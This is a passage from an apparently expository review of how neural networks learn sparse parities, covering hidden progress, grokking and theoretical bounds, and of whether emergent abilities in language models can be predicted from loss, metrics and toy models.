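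A rough calculation with k = 3 and blocks of 1,000 bits shows why. Suppose every weight starts at 1 and the loss is again minus the label times the output. On average, the irrelevant weights get no signal. The signal on each hidden weight is the product of the other two hidden weights, so all three grow slowly at first and then faster. If training follows the average gradient continuously, each hidden weight is 1/(1 − t) at time t, which is 2 halfway through and 10 at t = 0.9. But the other 999 bits in each block add up to random noise with a typical size of about 32, so at t = 0.9 the hidden bits barely affect the answer and the error is still about 49.2%. By t = 0.99 the hidden weights have reached 100, and the error is well under 1%. The weights grow smoothly throughout, and the sudden drop in error comes from the way the network turns weights into answers.

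The idealized network has a clean proof because its design suits the problem. It computes a product of k sums, which is already the form of the right answer, and the blocks reveal part of the location of the hidden bits. So neither theorem covers the case that most needs explaining, an ordinary network with ordinary random weights that learns from small batches. The Fourier gap probably operates there too, but the neuron's on-off pattern depends on its random weights and changes as those weights change, and nobody had shown that the gap lasts long enough.

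The SQ lower bound is also less firm for very small batches. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) points out that gradient descent on averages is an SQ method, but SGD with a batch size of one reads individual examples and belongs to a strictly more powerful class. The bound does not rule out such training beating n^k, although the networks in the 2022 experiments showed no sign of doing so on sparse parity.

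### Grokking on small datasets

The results above are for networks that never see an example twice. When Barak and colleagues trained networks on a small fixed set of examples, some fitted the whole set early but kept failing on new examples, and their test error fell only much later. Other researchers had already named this delay grokking. A network can therefore still be making slow, hidden progress towards the general rule after its training error reaches zero.

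Sparse parity has since become a standard test of the delay, and *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses it to evaluate a training method meant to shorten that delay. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), a plain network trained on sparse parity reached perfect training accuracy at epoch 70 and perfect test accuracy at epoch 137. With seven added mechanisms modelled on biology, it reached them at epochs 16 and 18. The fifteen best configurations all included two of these mechanisms, homeostasis and structural plasticity. The successful networks relied on a small set of neurons, which fits the idea that a small subnetwork learns the parity while the rest of the network memorizes. However, speeding up grokking by adding mechanisms is only indirect evidence about how it happens without them.

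### Trading data, compute, width and luck

With a fixed dataset, the number of examples becomes a resource to set against the others. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, which has Edelman, Goel and three of the other 2022 authors' names between them but not Barak's, turns the SQ argument into a single inequality. Training fails on at least one parity, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

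r·T / (τ²·δ) ≤ ½ · C(n, k)

Here r is the number of weights, T is the number of steps, τ is the error in the gradient and C(n, k) is the number of possible hidden sets. Estimating the gradient to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so 1/τ² stands for the amount of data. The quantity δ represents luck, since someone who accepts a small chance of success can use fewer weights, steps or examples. To avoid satisfying the inequality, an engineer can use about n^k weights, about n^k examples, or about n^(k/2) of each.

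An inequality of this kind only shows what is impossible, so Edelman and colleagues also proved that some of these trades work. They start each neuron with s weights at 1 and the rest at 0. A neuron whose s bits include the whole hidden set is a "lottery ticket", because its Fourier gap is as large as if there were only s bits in total. With n = 100, k = 4 and s = 21, about one neuron in 655 is a lottery ticket. It can detect the hidden bits with roughly 21³ (about 9,300) examples, while a neuron connected to every bit needs about a million. The full theorem requires about n² times as much data, but they believe they could remove this factor by truncating the gradients. For neurons that start with fewer than k nonzero weights, they proved only that one step produces a good subnetwork, not that further training uses it.

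They then trained about 200,000 networks, with widths from 10 to 100,000 neurons and datasets of 100 to a million examples. Wide networks learned parities from far fewer than n^k examples. In these experiments, more width never hurt, and it raised the chance of success and reduced the data and number of steps required. Starting each neuron with two nonzero weights worked best. Grokking appeared when the dataset was barely large enough. For some narrower networks, more data made success less likely or slower, the same effect Nakkiran and his co-authors had found in translation. This effect disappeared at larger widths.

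The benefit of width is compatible with the 2022 paper, in which a weak benefit from width was evidence against random search, because the two results concern different amounts of data. With an unlimited supply of new examples, a typical neuron eventually finds the hidden bits, and extra neurons add little. With few examples, only a neuron with an unusually good starting point can find them, and a wide network is more likely to contain one. A wide network therefore searches over starting points, but each neuron still has to learn the answer through its gradient.

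Edelman and colleagues also tried wide networks with sparse starting weights on 16 classification tasks with real tabular data, a kind of data on which neural networks often do worse than random forests (collections of decision trees). Width nearly always helped, and sparse starting weights sometimes did, particularly on small samples. Some of the networks beat tuned random forests. They describe these tests as preliminary, but few toy problems in learning theory have produced this much practical advice.

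### Later proofs

Since 2022, most theoretical work on the problem has tried to reduce the number of examples needed and to use more standard training procedures. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), theorists conjecture that standard networks need on the order of n^(k−1) online gradient steps when k is at least 2. They have proved this under particular assumptions, such as gradient descent on the exact average loss with added noise. The paper also shows that revealing one of the three hidden bits makes the problem easier, because it leaves a parity of degree 2, which a network can learn from roughly n examples.

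Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, came close to the limit by reducing the number of examples from about n^(k+1), as in the 2022 theorem, to about n^(k−1). Their method, sign SGD, moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the gradient is below a threshold, the weight stays the same apart from a small decay. Each neuron raises its weighted sum to the power k, which makes the average signal on irrelevant bits exactly zero, so a threshold can cleanly separate them from the relevant bits. But the network's designer has to know k in advance, and the second layer is never trained.

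The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The row for Glasgow (2023), who studied ordinary SGD for k = 2, follows the comparison by Kou and colleagues.

| Proof | Parities | Network width | Total examples | Examples per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* | even k | depends only on k | n^(k+1) | n^k |
| Edelman and colleagues | even k | (n/s)^k | s^(k−1)·n² | the whole dataset |
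| Glasgow (2023) | k = 2 | grows with log n | n | n |
| Kou and colleagues | general k | depends only on k | n^(k−1) | n^(k−1) |

Theory and experiment remain furthest apart in the last column. For n = 30 and k = 4, even Kou and colleagues' method needs batches on the order of 27,000 examples, again leaving out the constants, while the 2022 networks could learn from one example at a time.

Work from 2026 addresses the gap without closing it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* analyses a more realistic procedure, in which ordinary minibatch SGD trains both layers of a ReLU network at once, but only for a task built on k = 2. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* changes the data instead. Its examples come from a random walk, so each input closely resembles the one before, and a change in the label is a clue to which bits matter. The paper proves that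 a two-layer network can then learn any parity of fixed size k in about n steps, with batches of about n examples. It also proves a lower bound for large batches with a standard loss. Yet in an experiment with n = 50, k = 5 and a batch size of one, a network with the standard square loss learned the parity, and the paper suggests that small batches may behave qualitatively differently from those its theory covers.

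Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, build on the Fourier gap to ask how much width a network needs before any signal is visible. They measure width by how many different functions the neurons compute, since a thousand near-copies of one neuron are no better than one. For networks that start with nonnegative weights, they find that this effective width multiplied by the number of new examples has to reach about n^(k−1), and they give a construction that nearly achieves this bound. If the hidden set is already known, a network needs a width that depends only on k, so extra width can help a network find an answer that a much smaller one could express. Their learner is idealized: it receives noisy gradients and may use them in any way, provided that its first layer does not change when those gradients are all zero. Whether SGD can get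 close to the same trade-off is a separate question.

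## Sudden abilities in language models: what the results support

Large language models also seem to acquire some abilities all at once. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small language models lack it and large ones have it. Plotted against training compute, accuracy on a task that requires such an ability stays near chance across a range of smaller models and then rises sharply. Nobody can predict where the rise will come by extending the flat part of the curve. If these jumps resemble the ones in the parity experiments, models may be improving gradually before accuracy rises, and engineers might be able to measure that improvement.

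### Jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. In one of their examples, models of the GPT-3 family added two four-digit numbers. The ability seems to appear suddenly as the models grow if only a completely correct sum counts, but the same models improve gradually if the score is edit distance, which measures how far an answer is from the correct one.

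Suppose a sum has five digits and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. If that probability is 30%, the model gets the whole sum right 0.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from zero on a test of a few hundred questions. At 60% per digit, it gets the whole sum right 8% of the time, and at 90%, 59% of the time. Over the same range, the average number of wrong digits falls in a straight line, from 3.5 to 2 to 0.5.

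Jason Wei accepted the observation but did not think it ruled out emergence. He pointed out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that any rule for giving partial credit to 37 would be arbitrary. A smoother score would matter a great deal if it let people predict when correct answers will start to appear, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it does. In the 2022 data, the loss on correct answers improved even among small models whose accuracy was at chance, but he and his co-authors could not use that improvement to predict how accurate larger models would be.

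Wei also described jumps that remain when the score is changed. In a transliteration task using the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss had a large kink, and scores that give partial credit still jumped at the same model size. On some other tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it suddenly improves. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain that pattern by itself, because making each part of an answer more likely to be right cannot lower the chance that the whole answer is right. The mirage explanation is convincing for addition and probably for many similar tasks, but it doesn't explain every jump.

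### Tasks with many steps

Barak joined the dispute in December 2023 with *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on his blog Windows on Theory. He agreed that smooth progress can underlie a sudden gain in ability, and compared this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, while the share of successful attempts goes from almost none to almost all in a short time. He also used the parity networks as an example.

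He denied that this makes all emergence a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a model to get a series of steps right, and one mistake can make the later steps wrong. A mathematical proof with one false step, for example, is usually of little use. The difficulty of getting every step right is part of such tasks, and a more lenient score would only hide it.

If a task has k steps and the model succeeds at each one independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^k. This equals e^(−kL), where L = −ln p is the model's loss per step. For a task with 20 steps:

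| Success at each step | Loss per step | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

A model that improves from 50% to 90% accuracy per step has made most of the progress toward 99%, but it still fails at the whole task seven times out of eight. Improving from 90% to 99% per step raises its overall success rate by 70 percentage points.

Schaeffer and his co-authors had made the same observation about combined events, so the two sides agree on the mathematics. The formula also shows that a sharp rise can be predictable. Anyone who knows k and can measure L on smaller models could extrapolate L and estimate when the task will become feasible. Barak's conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that people often cannot break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it, and so don't know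 which loss to measure.

The average loss over ordinary text is a poor measure of whether a model can do a multi-step task. Suppose the task's 20 kinds of step together make up one millionth of the test text. If a model's accuracy on each kind rises from 50% to 99%, it goes from almost always failing the task to usually completing it, but its average loss falls by less than one millionth. Barak therefore argues that even if engineers can precisely predict the loss of a model trained with N operations, they may be unable to predict which tasks it will solve that a model trained with N/10 operations cannot.

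The assumption that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the answer is less secure. If a model notices and corrects half its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95%, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 12% to 36%. Errors can also cluster. A model that gets every step right on nine problems out of ten and every step wrong on the tenth still averages 90% per step, but it solves 90% of the problems. The jump may therefore be much more gradual than in the table, but it is no easier to predict, because different distributions of errors can give the same average.

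### From parities to language models

The parity jumps occur within a single network as it trains, whereas Wei and his co-authors compared different models after training. The two cases partly overlap because a larger compute budget usually allows longer training, so a plateau that ends late in training would look like a flat stretch among the models with smaller budgets. Barak's post also describes a language model whose performance jumped partway through training. The team behind this model, OpenAI's original GPT, tested whether it could judge a sentence's sentiment by comparing the probabilities it assigned to "very positive" and "very negative" as the next words.

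The parity experiments give some reason to expect jumps in ability from longer training, but much less reason to expect them from size alone. With an unlimited supply of examples, extra width helped the parity networks only a little. It helped more when data were scarce.

A version of the task with many parities comes closer to language modelling. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes earlier work in which each input began with a set of control bits. Exactly one was on, and it selected which parity determined the label. Some parities came up far more often than others. Networks learned the parities at different times, depending on how common each one was, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law. The earlier researchers conjectured that language models may learn in a similar way.

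This supports Barak's conclusion in a different way. In the original experiments, smooth growth in the weights underlay a sudden change in error. Here the curve is smooth only because it averages many jumps that happen at different times. Each jump appears in the loss on its own parity as well as in the accuracy, so a more gradual measure would not remove it. Someone who knew how often each parity occurred could predict the order in which a network would learn them, but nobody has a comparable list of frequencies for the skills that models learn from web text.

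Michaud and his co-authors then added tasks built from other tasks. In one experiment, the inputs had 64 task bits, and each of four simple tasks was to compute the parity of a different set of four bits. A composite task was to compute the parity of all 16. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. When the training data also included the four simple tasks, 27 out of 40 learned it. A network probably learns the four small parities first and then combines the results, so it never has to find 16 bits among 64 directly. Whether an ability appears can thus depend on whether the training data also include the simpler tasks it is built from. However, the researchers call the task "fairly contrived", and they do not know whether effects this strong occur in real tasks.

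A progress measure can warn of an ability only if it is available before the jump. Barak can plot the weights on the hidden bits because he knows which bits are hidden. Measuring the total distance the weights have moved requires no such knowledge, but that distance doesn't indicate what a network is about to learn, and weights also move when a network merely memorises its data.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, because they did not know beforehand how their network would solve its task. They trained a small Transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. The network showed the delay known as grokking. They inspected the trained network and found that it had turned addition into rotation. It represents the inputs a and b as angles around a circle and scores each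 possible answer c with terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), for a few frequencies w. These terms all reach their maximum at the right answer and largely cancel at wrong ones.

Nanda and his co-authors then went back to earlier stages of training and measured the loss with only those frequencies left in. This loss began to fall well before the ordinary test loss did. So researchers can find a progress measure by inspecting a network, at least when the network is small and the task has a neat mathematical solution. But Nanda's team found this one by studying a network that had already learned the task. Smaller models lack an emergent ability, so researchers have no such network to study until a large enough model exists. Engineers could still use the method to explain a jump afterwards, or to look for the same mechanism in later models.

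### What loss predicts

Loss is the one smooth quantity that developers can measure before an ability appears. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common measure of progress across companies and a basis for shared safety standards. The usual form is log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains with an example in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. One gives the model the words "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the words, or word fragments, in the test text. A probability of 25% contributes 1.39 and one of 50% contributes 0.69. Raschka points out that this measures prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds that it tracks perceived real-world performance remarkably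 well.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on held-out code from its own codebase. (Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training.) Judging by these figures, models with similar losses can differ greatly in what they can do. Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to the training that follows pretraining and to the shift to models that reason before they answer. The comparison may be somewhat off because OpenAI changed how it divides text into fragments in that period. Zvi also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would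 appear at which loss.

Barak described a slightly different problem, in which nobody could infer a larger model's new abilities from its predicted loss. The OpenAI figures mainly show that later training can add abilities while loss stays nearly constant. Anyone who wants to forecast abilities from pretraining loss has to deal with both problems.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Their graph shows loss against release date, whereas the usual scaling laws predict it from compute, data and model size. The faster fall therefore doesn't necessarily undermine Barak's argument, which treats predicting the loss as the easy part. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against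 training compute, which would be a better test.

The strongest evidence that loss predicts ability comes from models that anyone can download. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights. A simple formula using only the base model's log-perplexity and the release date explained 90% of the variation in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. At a fixed log-perplexity, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models were improving.

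Loss is therefore highly informative about general ability. But the index is an average over tasks, so it can rise smoothly while performance on individual tasks jumps, as the average did in the experiments with many parities. Ivanov also fitted the formula to existing models, which is easier than forecasting the next one. Barak's claim was about which particular tasks a larger model will solve, and these results don't refute it.

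### Can simple tasks support a science of deep learning?

Edelman defends using tasks such as parity as "model systems", a term from sciences in which researchers study a simple case to understand a complicated one. The data are simple and mathematically exact, but the trained network can still behave unexpectedly, and researchers have a realistic chance of finding out why. His five case studies include modular addition, the task that Nanda and his co-authors analyzed. In another, networks learn to infer the statistics of a random sequence from the sequence itself, a simple version of how language models pick up a pattern from their prompt.

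Simon and colleagues expect a broader theory of training that resembles physics, which they call learning mechanics. They compare solvable toy settings to the hydrogen atom. Physicists can calculate its behaviour exactly, and studying it taught them what to look for in larger atoms. One toy setting they cite is the deep linear network, which can learn the patterns in its data one after another, strongest first, with sharp transitions between them. Researchers have seen ordinary networks learn simple functions before complex ones in much the same way.

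They acknowledge that each toy model of a fully nonlinear network captures only part of what happens in training, and that no framework yet unites these models. They also expect their theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and sparse parity is both small and handcrafted. A good theory of large networks may therefore not apply to parities, and results about parities may not carry over to large networks.

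*Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response on the forum LessWrong, finds the case for some theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. The reviewer thinks the field has mostly explained things people already knew. The main exception is a set of rules for transferring training settings, such as the size of each step, from small networks to large ones, and engineers could have found those rules by experiment or from toy models. Engineers who train language models told the reviewer that the academic theory had not helped them. The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a network. After further reading, the reviewer took a somewhat kinder view of the work on very wide networks, but still thought a theory that explains generalization was far from established.

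This is a fair criticism of the programme, since predicting a new ability would be a much better test than explaining an old one, but it weakens Edelman's case less. In the discussion under the review, the reviewer says that toy models of how networks pack many features into few neurons have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses tools derived from them. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a more sympathetic response, also favours models that explain real data over strict proof, and suggests that theorists with a background in computer science have undervalued such models. Barak has that background, but his category of "theory without theorems" allows for this kind of work.

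Another participant in the discussion of *Quick Paper Review* concluded instead from the theory's poor record with the largest models that researchers need a better theory of data. The reviewer doubted that such a theory would be any more useful. The suggestion is plausible for emergent abilities, though, because in the experiments with many parities, the data largely determined when a network learned each task, and sometimes whether it learned the task at all. Simon and his co-authors mainly want to predict coarse averages over training, and Barak argues that an average can be predictable even when the individual abilities are not. The original parity task doesn't help much either, because its inputs are uniformly random bits with none of the structure that a theory of data would have to describe.
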